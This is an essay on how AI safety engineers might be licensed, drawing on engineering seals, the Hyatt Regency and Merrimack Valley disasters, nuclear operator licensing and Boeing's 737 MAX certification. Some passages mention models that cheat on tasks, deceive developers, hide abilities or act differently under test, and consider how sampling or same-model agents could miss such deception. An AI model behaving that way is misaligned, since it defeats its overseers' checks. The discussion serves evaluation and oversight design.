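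ISC2 requires candidates to have four years of paid full-time work in cybersecurity or AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Two of those years must be in cybersecurity, and one must be in at least two of the exam's domains. Candidates who currently hold the CISSP, ISC2's best-known certificate, or any of five other ISC2 credentials can use it in place of the whole requirement.

A security manager with a CISSP could qualify for the certificate without ever having worked on an AI system. Someone who has spent five years testing frontier models for dangerous abilities would still need two years in cybersecurity. That may be reasonable for a certificate in security, but a license for AI safety engineers would need a different rule.

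### What would count as supervised experience

Nobody can train under a licensed AI safety engineer yet, because there aren't any. A new board would have to admit the first group based on an exam and their past work, and then let them supervise the next group.

A four-year experience requirement would also be awkward. A board that applied it today would admit only people who were already doing this work when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Many of them would have spent the first of those years working on models far weaker than the ones they now have to judge.

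Job titles are not much help either, so a board would do better to count tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (2026) reports that ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, said banks and hospitals still describe AI security jobs very differently.

A panel of accountants and AI specialists discussed the same problem for outside assessors in May 2025. The AI governance researcher Cari Miller said there was "no university course for this", according to ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025). Gareth James, a partner at the accounting firm EY, thought assessors should have used AI systems and helped to build them. EY gives its staff this experience by letting them try out AI on the firm's own systems before it sells the results to clients.

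The board could ask a frontier safety engineer for a portfolio. The candidate might have to run one capability evaluation from start to finish, then let a colleague try to get a higher score out of the same model. The portfolio could also include an investigation of suspicious logs, and a section of a safety case with a reviewer's objections and the candidate's replies. This could take a strong candidate two years and a weak one more than six.

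The developer controls the experience that candidates need for a license. It assigns the work, grants access to the model and would normally vouch for the candidate. A manager could delay a troublesome junior engineer's license by keeping that person off evaluations. Engineers would therefore depend on their employer to obtain a credential meant to make them independent of it.

An outside assessor could read the portfolio instead of relying on the manager's account, though the reports might contain trade secrets or details that would help someone make a weapon. Candidates could also spend some of their training at a public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Either arrangement would cost money, but without one of them I expect developers would have too much say over who gets a license.

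### Britain starts with individuals

Britain has the most developed government plan for an AI assurance profession among those discussed here. Its 2025 roadmap compared credentialing individuals, certifying methods and accrediting firms, and chose to start with individuals. Much of the case for that choice is that the other two options have problems.

Under the second option, a firm would get a quality mark for a particular process, such as its way of auditing a model for bias. The UK government worried that this would be slow and costly. It pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval took six months to a year on average and the cost put many firms off. Assessors also combine methods differently for each client. Because best practice is still emerging, a certificate could imply agreement on methods that does not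 exist and make it harder for the firm to change its methods later.

The government found it hard to write general accreditation requirements for firms that offer such different services, and there were few technical standards to assess them against.

Individual credentials avoid some of this, since a well-trained person can switch to a better method without waiting for anyone to recertify it. But the shortage of standards affects them too, and the government still thought it premature to set up a regulated body. Earlier research by CDEI, then the government's center for data ethics, supported this view. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) drew on interviews with experts in fields such as aerospace and nuclear safety, and found that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature. CDEI still advised starting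 the discussion early so that certification and technical standards could develop together.

The roadmap also drew on research with the Alan Turing Institute into what AI auditors need to know. All auditors needed to understand risks, regulation and the sector in which a system operates. Those who review a company's governance needed more skill in leadership and strategy, while those who test the system needed deeper technical knowledge. Firms mostly trained their own auditors, because outside courses were expensive and had little practical use.

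The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 15 professionals and experts, who agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, fluency in the law and experience of risk management. They did not agree on how much of each assessors need or who should certify them. The institute recommended separate tracks for different specialties. This would suit frontier safety well, since an expert in biological weapons and an expert in securing AI agents have little reason to take the same exam.

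In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to begin building the profession. BCS, which leads it, lists five workstreams, each with something to deliver in the first year:

- Skills and competencies: a framework of what people need to know to practice AI assurance.
- Ethics and registration: a voluntary code of ethics, and a process for registering people who follow it.
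- Information access: a statement of what assessors need to see for different kinds of work.
- Data standards: recommendations on which standards to adopt and how to make the British framework compatible with those of other countries.
- Building the profession: recommendations on growth and on the path to formal recognition, including the choice between certification and registration.

The last workstream will consider internal as well as third-party assurance, which is the part most relevant to a developer's own safety staff. The founding members include the national accreditation service, the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the Ada Lovelace Institute, but no AI developers. Companies can contribute through an advisory group led by techUK, a technology trade association.

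The consortium does not appear to have published a draft of the code, the skills framework or the map of information needs. All three were still in progress when techUK's *One year on* (2026) announced a meeting for September 28 to discuss them. In early December, techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* still described the work on the profession as under way. The first year runs until June 2027, so the work is not late. The first certificate is still likely to be for auditors, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), so a developer's employees may have to wait longer.

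The market for certified products is moving faster. In October 2026 BSI launched three assessment schemes, one of which tests whether chatbots and similar tools give correct and consistent answers, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

### What the existing exams leave out

Many certificates are available to individuals. Korinchak (2026), in *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role*, lists exams from several bodies, including CompTIA's SecAI+, which launched in February 2026. The training company EC-Council added four more certificates that month, covering basic AI literacy, program management, attacks on AI systems, and governance and ethics (The Hacker News, *EC-Council Expands AI Certification Portfolio to Strengthen U.S. AI Workforce Readiness*, 2026). ISACA, an association for IT auditors and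 risk managers, offers a 90-question exam on AI risk, 37 percent of which covers governance and risk frameworks.

Some of this is directly useful to a frontier safety engineer. EC-Council's offensive security certificate covers finding weaknesses in language models and simulating attacks on them, which is a large part of red teaming. ISC2's domains include model security, which is relevant to preventing the theft of weights, and incident response, which is relevant to monitoring. ISC2's material on access control should also help engineers who confine agents to sealed-off environments.

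But these exams mostly treat AI as something to protect or manage. Marks gave prompt injection, data poisoning and model inversion as examples of what security teams struggle with. In these attacks, an outsider hides instructions in the system's input, corrupts its training data or extracts private information from it. A frontier safety engineer also has to consider what the model might do when nobody is attacking it, such as cheating on a task or deceiving its developer.

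None of the published domain titles and summaries of these exams mentions the following tasks:

- Getting a model to show its full ability in a dangerous field, and judging when a low score means that it really lacks the ability.
- Choosing the level of ability at which a developer should add safeguards or stop.
- Finding out whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test.
- Writing a safety case for a release, or finding the hole in someone else's.

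Some exams may include a few questions on these subjects under a broader heading. Probably none of the exams tests them thoroughly, because the organizations that offer the exams serve companies that mostly buy AI and leave these tasks to the developer.

The exams can't easily test character either. Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, told a conference in September that professionalism includes moments "in which you're required to challenge something, even if doing so is awkward" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). Four in five BCS members in a recent survey wanted recognized training or certification in AI ethics. A candidate risks nothing by picking the brave answer on a multiple-choice test, so a good score is little evidence of what the same person would do the week before a launch.

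Technical judgment is easier to examine where experts agree. An exam might ask candidates what they can conclude from a model's poor score on a test of laboratory skills if the model refused to answer a third of the questions. But reviewers would probably drop a question about how many more weeks of testing a model needs, because that question has no single right answer.

A practical exam would come much closer to the job than any multiple-choice paper. Examiners could train a small model to hide a harmless ability, such as solving a certain kind of puzzle, and give candidates two days and a fixed amount of computing power to find it. Because the examiners would know what they hid, they could grade the results without the frequent disagreements over the old PE essays. They could also include a model with nothing hidden, to catch candidates who always report a danger. However, skill with small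 models might not carry over fully to frontier ones, and the examiners would have to build new models for each sitting.

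## The right to sign off, and the exemption for employees of industrial firms

Passing even a good practical exam gives an engineer no more say over a release. In older branches of engineering, that say comes from a reserved act, which only a license holder may lawfully perform. US states require a professional engineer (PE) to approve the drawings for roads, bridges, dams and buildings, and to stamp them with a personal seal. A client or employer can press the engineer to hurry, but cannot lawfully proceed without the seal.

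### Responsible charge

State rules let a PE seal only work they had responsible charge of, because the seal would mean little if a PE could stamp anything for a fee. North Carolina's engineering board explains in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) that the engineer must supervise the work while it is under way, have the authority to "change, reject or approve" it, and know it well enough to answer questions about the decisions behind it.

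Under the definition in NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), the PE must take part from conception to completion, and reviewing documents that others have already prepared does not count. A PE who first sees a set of drawings after others have finished them can't properly seal them, however careful the review.

The engineer who seals the drawings is responsible for them, including the parts that other people drew. An accident in Missouri tested how far that responsibility goes.

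### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On July 17, 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. Jack Gillum, the president of the structural engineering firm, had put his seal on the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, a licensed engineer on his staff, had run the project. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*, Judge Smith (1988) described their conduct and upheld the loss of their licenses.

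In the original design, six steel rods ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway and then the lower one. Each walkway rested directly on the rods, so the connections at the upper walkway carried only that walkway. The steel fabricator, Havens, proposed a design that would be easier to make, in which one set of rods would hold the upper walkway and a second set would hang the lower walkway from the upper one. The upper connections would then carry both walkways, twice the original load.

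Nobody had properly designed those connections. Duncan testified that he expected Havens to design them, while Havens took Duncan's drawings to show a finished design. When a technician asked Duncan about the change, he replied that it was "basically the same". He also assured an architect that it was safe without doing the calculations to check. After the atrium roof collapsed during construction, the owner paid the firm to check the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel personally. The firm checked only the roof steel but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

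The engineers argued that their profession customarily left such connections to the fabricator. The court ruled that custom could not override the statute, which made the owner of a seal responsible for the whole engineering project unless he expressly disclaimed part of it. Gillum had disclaimed nothing, so he was responsible for Duncan's failures as well as his own. The state board revoked both men's licenses and the firm's certificate. A professional society has much weaker sanctions. The American Society of Civil Engineers, for example, barred an engineer from membership for three years (ASCE 2007).

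Two parts of the ruling would carry over well to AI. First, the board could discipline the engineers whether or not anything collapsed, because the offense was neglecting the duty to check. A board for AI safety engineers could likewise act on a reckless approval before anyone got hurt. Second, the court upheld a definition of gross negligence as conscious indifference to a professional duty, which is worse than an oversight. An engineer who studied the evidence and judged it wrongly would be in a much better position than one who signed without studying it.

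The case is good evidence that a seal can establish who is responsible, but it also shows that a seal doesn't guarantee safety. Two licensed engineers were in charge of the Hyatt project, and one of them sealed the drawings. Discipline was also slow. The board filed its complaint in February 1984, and the appeal lasted until 1988.

Havens' staff faced no such discipline. Missouri did not require a license for a manufacturer's full-time employees who did engineering on its products. The judge thought this exemption made the project engineer's responsibility even more important, since the legislature could hardly have meant to let a licensed engineer pass that responsibility to people outside the board's authority. Most engineers in American industry are also outside the authority of licensing boards.

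### How industry got its exemption

Wyoming passed the first US engineering license law in 1907, and by 1950 every state had one. Around 1940, industrial firms and public utilities began to push back. According to Bracken, a former chair of Florida's licensing board who draws on a law paper by Paul Spinden, they sought exemptions for their own employees rather than repeal of the laws. They argued that the public needed no further protection if the firm took responsibility for its engineers' work and paid for their negligence. *NSPE Makes Progress in Campaign Against Exemptions* (Golden 2017) reports another explanation, that the exemptions were a concession to get industry to accept licensing at all.

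Florida's statute, for example, contains a broad exemption. If a company does not sell engineering services, its full-time staff need no license to design, make or service its manufactured products. Employees of regulated utilities are also exempt, as are both employees and contractors of defense and aerospace companies. None of these people may call themselves professional engineers.

Exemptions are clearly the norm, though counts of them differ because people count different things. Hamilton (2019) writes in *After Tragedy, Calls To End License Exemption*, an article for NSPE, that 53 states and territories have some form of exemption. The engineer Stuart Walesh found them in the District of Columbia and every state except Arkansas and Oklahoma, according to Machine Design's *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk* (2022). These lists are not entirely reliable,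 since federal investigators had put Arkansas among the states that exempt utilities.

They also cover a large part of the profession. Design World describes the great majority of practicing US engineers as unlicensed but gives no percentage. Golden adds that most engineers in industry get no encouragement from their employers to get licensed.

These exemptions describe employees like safety engineers at AI developers, who work full-time on a product their company sells. Lawyers could argue over whether a language model is a "manufactured product", but a legislature that only added AI safety to its existing engineering law would risk requiring licenses for consultants and not for developers' own staff. To cover the staff, the law would have to say expressly that the exemption does not apply to them.

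### The Merrimack Valley explosions

The exemption for utilities drew criticism after gas fires and explosions in and around Lawrence, Massachusetts, on September 13, 2018. They killed one person, sent 22 to the hospital, and damaged 131 buildings. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019) traced the disaster to a plan for replacing old pipes.

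Devices called regulators fed gas from a high-pressure system into the low-pressure one that served people's homes. They measured the low pressure through small pipes, called sensing lines, attached to an old iron main. The crew disconnected that main, as planned. The pressure inside it fell, so the regulators opened fully and sent gas into homes at far too high a pressure. Someone should have moved the sensing lines to the new main first, but the plan left out that step.

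The engineer who signed the plan had a degree but not yet enough experience to take the PE exam. Two PEs at the gas company also had to review and sign off on the project as part of their jobs. Neither had responsible charge of it, and Massachusetts did not require them to seal anything. The department that maintained the regulators took no part in the reviews. A construction manager signed three times without objecting, although he had emailed about the need to move the sensing lines. A signature evidently does little good when the signer is not answerable for the whole plan.

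The NTSB named weak engineering management as the probable cause and a poorly protected gas system as a contributing factor. It did not include the missing seal in either, but it said that a review by every department, together with a PE's seal, would likely have caught the mistake. This is plausible, especially since a nearly identical accident had happened in El Paso in 1977. But a thorough review by the right department might have been enough without the seal. Two of the reviewers were PEs, which is a reason to doubt that a license is enough by itself, though NSPE could fairly reply that neither had responsible charge.

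In November 2018 the NTSB urged Massachusetts to end its exemption for utilities, and on December 31 the governor signed a narrower law that covered only gas work that could pose a material risk to public safety. The gas company's parent, NiSource, also began requiring seals on complex projects, such as those that change the pressure in a system, but not on many routine jobs. AI developers would need a similar distinction, because they change their products often and an engineer who had to sign every small update would soon stop reading them.

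The NTSB then asked every other state with an exemption for gas projects to remove it. NTSB's *Overpressurized Gas Distribution System Caused Explosions, Fires* gave the number of these states as 31, which the agency later corrected to 34. CBS News' *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions* reported an official's complaint that all 50 states require a license to cut hair.

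Other states moved more slowly than Massachusetts. New York had a bill pending when the NTSB issued its report. By early 2020, Virginia's licensing board had drafted an amendment, while Illinois and Maine were still considering their replies, according to NSPE's *Federal Safety Agency Challenges License Exemptions* (2020). Walesh wrote in 2022 that several states had removed the exemption or were thinking about doing so, but did not name them.

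APGA (2019), the association of publicly owned gas utilities, agreed that people with the right knowledge should approve construction drawings, but disputed that a PE license was the only way to prove that knowledge. AI developers could make the same objection more convincingly, because the current PE exams do not test the ability to evaluate a frontier model.

### Ontario's abandoned repeal

Ontario nearly ended an exemption that covers much of its manufacturing industry. The exemption lets unlicensed employees do engineering work on the machinery their employer uses to make products. It is narrower than Florida's, and the people most at risk are the factory's own workers. No other Canadian province had such a rule, according to *Update on the Repeal of the Industrial Exception* (2016), published by PEO, the body that licenses Ontario's engineers.

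The province passed the repeal in 2010 but never brought it into force. It set a start date of March 1, 2013, moved it to September, and in June postponed it indefinitely. In March 2017 the legislature canceled the repeal. The government had said it wanted to give businesses more flexibility to hire non-engineers for this work, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Ontario government cuts red tape, keeps industrial exception* (2016).

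Manufacturers had lobbied hard against the repeal. In *Repeal Of The Industrial Exception*, Howcroft wrote for their trade association that companies did not know which tasks counted as professional engineering and would have to check every job in the plant. They might also need to hire licensed staff, pay higher wages and insurance premiums, and reorganize work around the few people who could approve it. He also warned that quality might fall, because a licensed engineer was not always the person who knew the machine best. A few of the association's members supported the repeal as a way to stop unqualified people doing engineering.

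The carmakers' main argument was that Ontario already required a professional engineer to approve a safety review before a factory started up new or altered equipment. Mark Nantais, president of the Canadian Vehicle Manufacturers' Association, said repeal would bring "no clear safety enhancement" in the association's *Leading Automobile Manufacturers Commend Ontario for Supporting Manufacturing and Worker Safety* (2013). This was a serious point, because the province already had something close to sign-off at the most important moment, and repeal would have extended licensing to the work that came before it.

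Manufacturers said the cost could reach $196 million, while PEO estimated $1.7 million because it expected only 7 percent of manufacturing sites to be affected. Much of the gap probably reflects the uncertainty that Howcroft described, since a company that doesn't know which jobs need a license will budget for most of them.

PEO had little evidence of harm to set against these costs. Its researchers searched accident statistics, prosecutions and government investigations for injuries linked to unlicensed engineering. They found four incidents, two of them fatal, according to PEO's history of the campaign. PEO finished the study in January 2017, more than a year after the government had announced that it would keep the exception. The true number of incidents might be much higher, as PEO had trouble getting accident data, but the four it found do not show that licensed engineers would have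 done better. Brown and Keidan (2017), PEO's own lobbyists, wrote in *End of Repeal Opens New Doors* that PEO got an agreement to share information with the labor ministry.

Ontario's experience is a warning for AI licensing about delay and unclear definitions. Employers had more than six years to organize after the repeal passed, and they could truthfully say that nobody had told them exactly what it covered. A law that reserved one act for license holders, such as approving the release of a model above a stated size, would be much harder to attack as unclear.

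### Should employees of a responsible company be exempt?

*Industrial Exemption*, a statement from the public affairs arm of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives a more principled defense of the exemption. It encourages engineers to get licensed but supports the exemption for companies that are properly insured and have adequate safeguards, arguing that these companies have enough at stake in the quality of their products to protect the public. It also objects that an engineer whose employer operates in several states may need several licenses, each with its own continuing education rules. The public affairs arm offers to reconsider its position if most licensing boards make it easy to transfer a license. The chemical engineers' institute endorsed the statement.

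NSPE (2014) restates the organization's policy that states should phase out the exemption for engineers in responsible charge of work that could endanger the public. Hamilton compares a license to a seat belt, which doesn't prevent crashes but improves the odds. She concedes that licensed engineers make mistakes and that unlicensed ones can be competent, but argues that a license sets a minimum standard and gives the public someone to hold accountable.

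Walesh believes that exemptions encourage companies to put profit before safety. He lists disasters at organizations that did not have to put licensed engineers in charge, including the space shuttle Challenger, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig and the Boeing 737 MAX. But he admits that nobody has yet shown with data that exemptions have this effect. His list doesn't show it either, because nearly all large American manufacturers are exempt, so most of their disasters would happen at exempt firms even if licensing made no difference.

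Michael Hernke, a PE with experience in manufacturing, makes a simpler argument in a letter published in NSPE's *Pipeline Explosion and Licensing Exemptions* (2019). He thought the most valuable result of ending the exemption would be to give engineers the final say. Without that authority, he wrote, a licensed engineer can object to the point of quitting and the defective product can still reach the customer. He is right, so removing the exemption would achieve little at an AI developer unless the law also reserved the release decision for licensed engineers.

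ASME's argument is weakest for the most dangerous AI systems. A gas company has a reason to be careful because it can be made to pay for burned houses. A model that helped someone start a pandemic could do more damage than its developer could pay for, so liability gives the developer less reason to be careful. ASME supports the exemption only for firms with proper insurance, and probably no one could insure a loss of that size. Its complaint about multiple state licenses is fair, but Sharma's proposed federal license would deal with it.

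### A signature before release

Suppose a law barred a developer from releasing a frontier model until a licensed safety engineer had signed the model's safety case on biological attacks. The engineer would sign for one version of the model, offered to particular users with particular filters. If the developer later weakened a filter or gave the model new tools, it would need another signature.

To have responsible charge, the engineer would have to join the project before testing began. They would need to approve the test plan, have access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and be able to order more tests. The file would include the following:

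- the results of every capability test, including abandoned ones, with the time and computing power spent on each
- attempts to get past the filters, and how many succeeded
- logs of the company's own use of the model
- an assessment of how easily someone could steal the weights
- known gaps in the evidence

No single person is likely to be expert in all of this. Missouri Revised Statutes' *Personal seal, how used* now lets a signer name the documents that a seal covers and disclaim the rest. A biologist could therefore sign for the capability tests and a security engineer for the protection of the weights. But something important might then go unchecked, as the walkway connections did. For example, the biologist might rely on the filters to stop an attacker, while the security engineer assumes that a stolen copy, which would have no filters, is too weak to be dangerous. One engineer should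 also have to sign for the whole argument, including the assumptions that connect its parts.

If the engineer refused to sign off, the release would stop. The engineer would give the company written reasons and send a copy to the licensing board. The company could then run the missing tests, tighten a filter or offer the model to fewer people. Employment law would determine whether it could also fire the engineer.

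The developer could also look for another signer. Suppose it employs ten licensed engineers, each with an independent 20 percent chance of approving a doubtful safety case. If it could ask them one after another, the chance that at least one would sign would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If the law allowed only one second opinion, the chance would be 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent. Real engineers at the same company would not judge independently, but the company could also choose whom to ask first.

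In building work, the rule on responsible charge makes it harder to replace the person who signs. In *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent v. Missouri Board of Architects*, an architect refused to seal his plans until the developer paid him another $17,000. The developer hired Bird, an engineer, who reviewed the plans, made the changes needed for planning approval and sealed every page. Nobody called the result substandard, but the state board still tried to discipline him. Judge Wolff described the question as whether an engineer may be disciplined for sealing plans drafted largely by someone he had not personally supervised.

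A strict rule would require a new signer to redo much of the work. This would protect the public from a quick replacement, but it could also let one stubborn engineer hold up a sound project. For AI, a reasonable compromise would be to allow one second signer, chosen by the board, not the company. The second signer would have to read the first engineer's objections, repeat the disputed tests and answer each point in writing. A second signer who ignored a documented objection could well lose the license, because doing so would closely resemble the conscious indifference that the Missouri court condemned.

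The law would also have to require a signature for internal use. Otherwise, a developer that could not release a model might still use it for its own research.

### When AI agents did the work

All of this assumes that the signer can understand and direct the work behind the safety case. AI agents now do a growing share of such work. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models and covers research in general, so the share for safety evaluations could be higher or lower.

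Engineering boards have so far kept the traditional rule. NCEES adopted the position in 2025 that the license holder keeps ultimate responsibility for decisions and must check AI output independently before using it. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) shared this position with the state's engineers but noted that it was not Idaho law. Architects' boards have taken a similar position but plan to reassess what counts as responsible control, according to Building Enclosure's *NCARB's Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*.

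NSPE's ethics board considered an example in which an engineer used AI for a report and a set of design drawings. The engineer checked the report's main facts against journal articles, and the board accepted that the report had remained under the engineer's direction and control. It faulted the handling of the client's private data and the lack of citations. The engineer gave the drawings only a quick look, and they had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local rules required. The board concluded that the engineer had not kept responsible charge of the drawings. It compared the AI to an intern, whose work an engineer may use after setting the limits and challenging the results.

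The comparison works for one report or one set of drawings, but less well when hundreds of agents run an evaluation over a weekend and produce more text than a person could read in a year. Raybon, the director of Florida's engineering board, has asked whether an engineer can truly review and approve something an algorithm produced. North Carolina's board says the engineer must be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. Taken literally, that would rule out most large evaluations by agents, since no person could repeat them by hand.

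Checking a sample is more practical, but it can miss rare problems. Suppose agents review 10,000 transcripts of a model's behavior and report no deception. The engineer reads 300 chosen at random and also finds none. If 1 percent of the transcripts contained deception, the chance that none of those 300 would is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The engineer can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 percent, but that still allows for almost 100 deceptive transcripts. A sample of 300 is far too small if even one deceptive transcript would be reason to stop a release.

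The engineer could also plant known examples of deception among the transcripts and count how many the agents find. This tests the reviewing process directly, though only for the kinds of deception the engineer thought to plant.

If the agents run on the model they are testing, or on a closely related model, the same flaw could affect both the product and the check on it. The two pressure regulators at the Merrimack Valley station failed in this way. One was meant to back up the other, but both measured pressure in the same abandoned main. Repeating the most important tests with another developer's model would help, although models trained on similar data may share some weaknesses.

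An engineer can therefore have responsible charge of work that agents carry out, but only by choosing what to test, setting the pass and fail criteria before seeing any results, and verifying the main findings by a method that does not depend on the same model. An engineer who lets agents design the tests, interpret the results and write the safety case, and then reads the finished document, does not have responsible charge under NSPE's definition. At present a developer could probably meet these conditions for a major release, though it would take extra time. Meeting them will get harder if agents keep taking over research at the pace Anthropic reports.

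Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that licensing has no good account of what a credential certifies when its holder did not produce the substance of the work. One alternative he suggests is to make signers strictly liable for AI output, so that they would answer for errors even if they had been careful. That may work for a routine contract or a small building, but a frontier model could cause damage so far beyond any engineer's savings that strict liability would mostly discourage sensible people from signing. His idea of certifying the workflow suits frontier models better. An outside body could test a developer's evaluation agents on models with known hidden faults, and the licensed engineer would then answer for using the approved setup properly and for investigating anything it could not explain.

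## Licensed employees in nuclear power, aviation and medicine manufacture

A licensed safety engineer who signed off on a model's release would still be paid by its developer. The PE seal offers few examples of this arrangement because most engineers in industry are exempt from licensing. There are many more in nuclear power, aircraft design and medicine production, where a named employee holds a public authorization to do something the company needs done.

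### Reactor operators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants and the people who operate them. Its rules for operators are in *Operators' Licenses* (1987), in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. An operator may use any control that directly changes the reactor's power, and a senior operator may also direct other operators.

A candidate for a reactor operator's license needs the backing of the plant's owner, which must certify the candidate's training and health, show that it needs another operator, and ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in writing to examine the candidate. The candidate must already have made at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or chain reaction, either at the plant or on a simulator that copies it.

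The written exam samples up to 14 topics, from reactor physics to the plant's own emergency procedures. The senior operator exam adds seven more, including the limits in the plant's license and the reasons for them. In the operating test, candidates walk through the plant and then usually work on a simulator, where they may have to interpret alarms, handle an emergency and show that they can work as part of a control room crew. Candidates who fail can reapply after two months the first time, six months the second time and two years each time after that.

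The company can write and grade the written exam and prepare the operating test. The NRC must approve both beforehand and can choose to do this work itself. This is a sensible way to use the company's knowledge of its own plant without letting it decide alone what counts as competence.

A license covers only the listed controls at one facility. To keep the license active, an operator at a power plant must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who works less than that must complete 40 supervised hours, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to the controls.

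Operators must also complete a requalification program, which the company runs in cycles of no more than two years. Each cycle includes a comprehensive written exam, and operators take an operating test every year. The standard program lists 27 maneuvers and malfunctions. Operators practice 12 of them every year, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power, and the others every two years. The NRC may instead approve a program that the company has based on an analysis of the operators' jobs.

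Until 1994, operators also had to pass a requalification exam conducted by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) during each six-year license. The NRC's *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994) ended that requirement. The agency now approves the company's program, can inspect the company's exams, and can still give its own.

The license expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves the company or the company decides that the operator no longer needs it. The company doesn't have to allege misconduct. A hospital, by contrast, can't end a physician's license. An operator who moves to a comparable plant may be excused from a new exam because of recent experience, but must first learn the new plant's procedures and needs the new employer's support.

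Even so, operators have real authority. Federal rules require a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running, and the NRC approves its operating limits. For newer plants, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 10* requires the owner of a plant that falls outside certain limits to shut it down or follow an approved remedy. An operator who insists on a shutdown can point to a written limit that the manager can't change. Firing the operator wouldn't remove the limit, and a replacement would need a license for the same plant.

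Some newer plants will have a much weaker version of the license. Part 53, a newer set of reactor rules, has a separate class for designs that meet criteria for dealing with accidents largely without their operators' help. At these plants, eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* licenses anyone employed in the operating position, without an individual application, until they leave it. The employer gives the exams under an NRC-approved program and must let an NRC representative attend. The NRC can still suspend an individual. Operators at other Part 53 plants need a personal license, which also ends with their employment.

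The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* counts the general license among the changes that make the new rules more flexible. That may be reasonable where the NRC has examined a design and found that its safety depends little on the operators. But a general license does almost nothing to protect an operator's independence, since the employer effectively grants the license by hiring the operator and ends it by reassigning them. An AI law that licensed everyone on a developer's safety team this way would have the same weakness, and no regulator has found a frontier model safe by design.

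### From individual engineers to company units

American aircraft makers do much of the government's checking themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must decide whether a new design meets its safety standards, but it has too few engineers to examine everything, and Congress allows it to delegate the work.

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, called designated engineering representatives, to examine and test designs on its behalf. Some were company employees and others were consultants who could work for any client. They dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites a former Boeing engineer who worked under both this system and its replacement. He told the Seattle Times that representatives under the old system knew they would lose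 their livelihood if they didn't make decisions as the FAA would. He thought that check had disappeared.

The FAA established the replacement, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in 2005 and fully introduced it in 2009. Under ODA, the agency authorizes the company, which runs a unit of employees who make findings for the government. A company with enough experience could choose the members of its unit with little FAA involvement. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members.

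ODA was meant to free the FAA's engineers for new and risky designs. It also put Boeing's managers and advisers between the unit members and the agency. As a result, fewer questions reached the FAA, but an international review found that the arrangement stopped unit members from sharing their concerns freely. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, so each engineer had more than 60 unit members to oversee.

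The FAA also delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification work to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks.

### What went wrong on the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a sensor. The House committee's Democratic staff investigated for 18 months and strongly criticized both Boeing and the FAA in their report.

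Boeing surveyed its unit members in 2016, when certification was at its busiest. Of those who replied, 39 percent perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Two senior managers on the MAX program told the committee they knew about the survey but did not consider pressure a significant problem. The FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020, according to a government audit cited by Claims Journal (2020).

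The survey is valuable because Boeing conducted it before the crashes, when neither side had a disaster to explain. But it records employees' perceptions, so it can't establish how often managers changed decisions.

The committee's cases are more troubling, and most of them don't involve open threats. Several unit members knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a result the pilot called catastrophic. The unit members never told the FAA, because no rule required them to. In 2016 another unit member asked whether MCAS might activate repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the question, found no real violation of a requirement and made minor adjustments, but the FAA did not hear about the concern. A year later, a unit member failed to tell the agency that a cockpit alert was not working on most of the fleet.

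A fourth case is in dispute. In 2013 a unit member approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, after Boeing staff worried that calling it new could mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing told the committee that its team had agreed to keep the name MCAS, but the committee's staff replied that the same record limited the name to internal use.

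These people held a public authorization and some of them noticed the danger, yet the information stayed inside the company. To get it out, they needed a clear duty to report surprising results and an easy way to reach the FAA, as well as protection from bullying. Walesh argues in Machine Design's *Getting Rid of Engineering Licensing-Exemption Law* (2022) that putting PEs in charge at Boeing could well have prevented the disasters. That may be right, but Boeing's unit members already had a duty to represent the FAA's interests, so another credential alone might not have made much difference.

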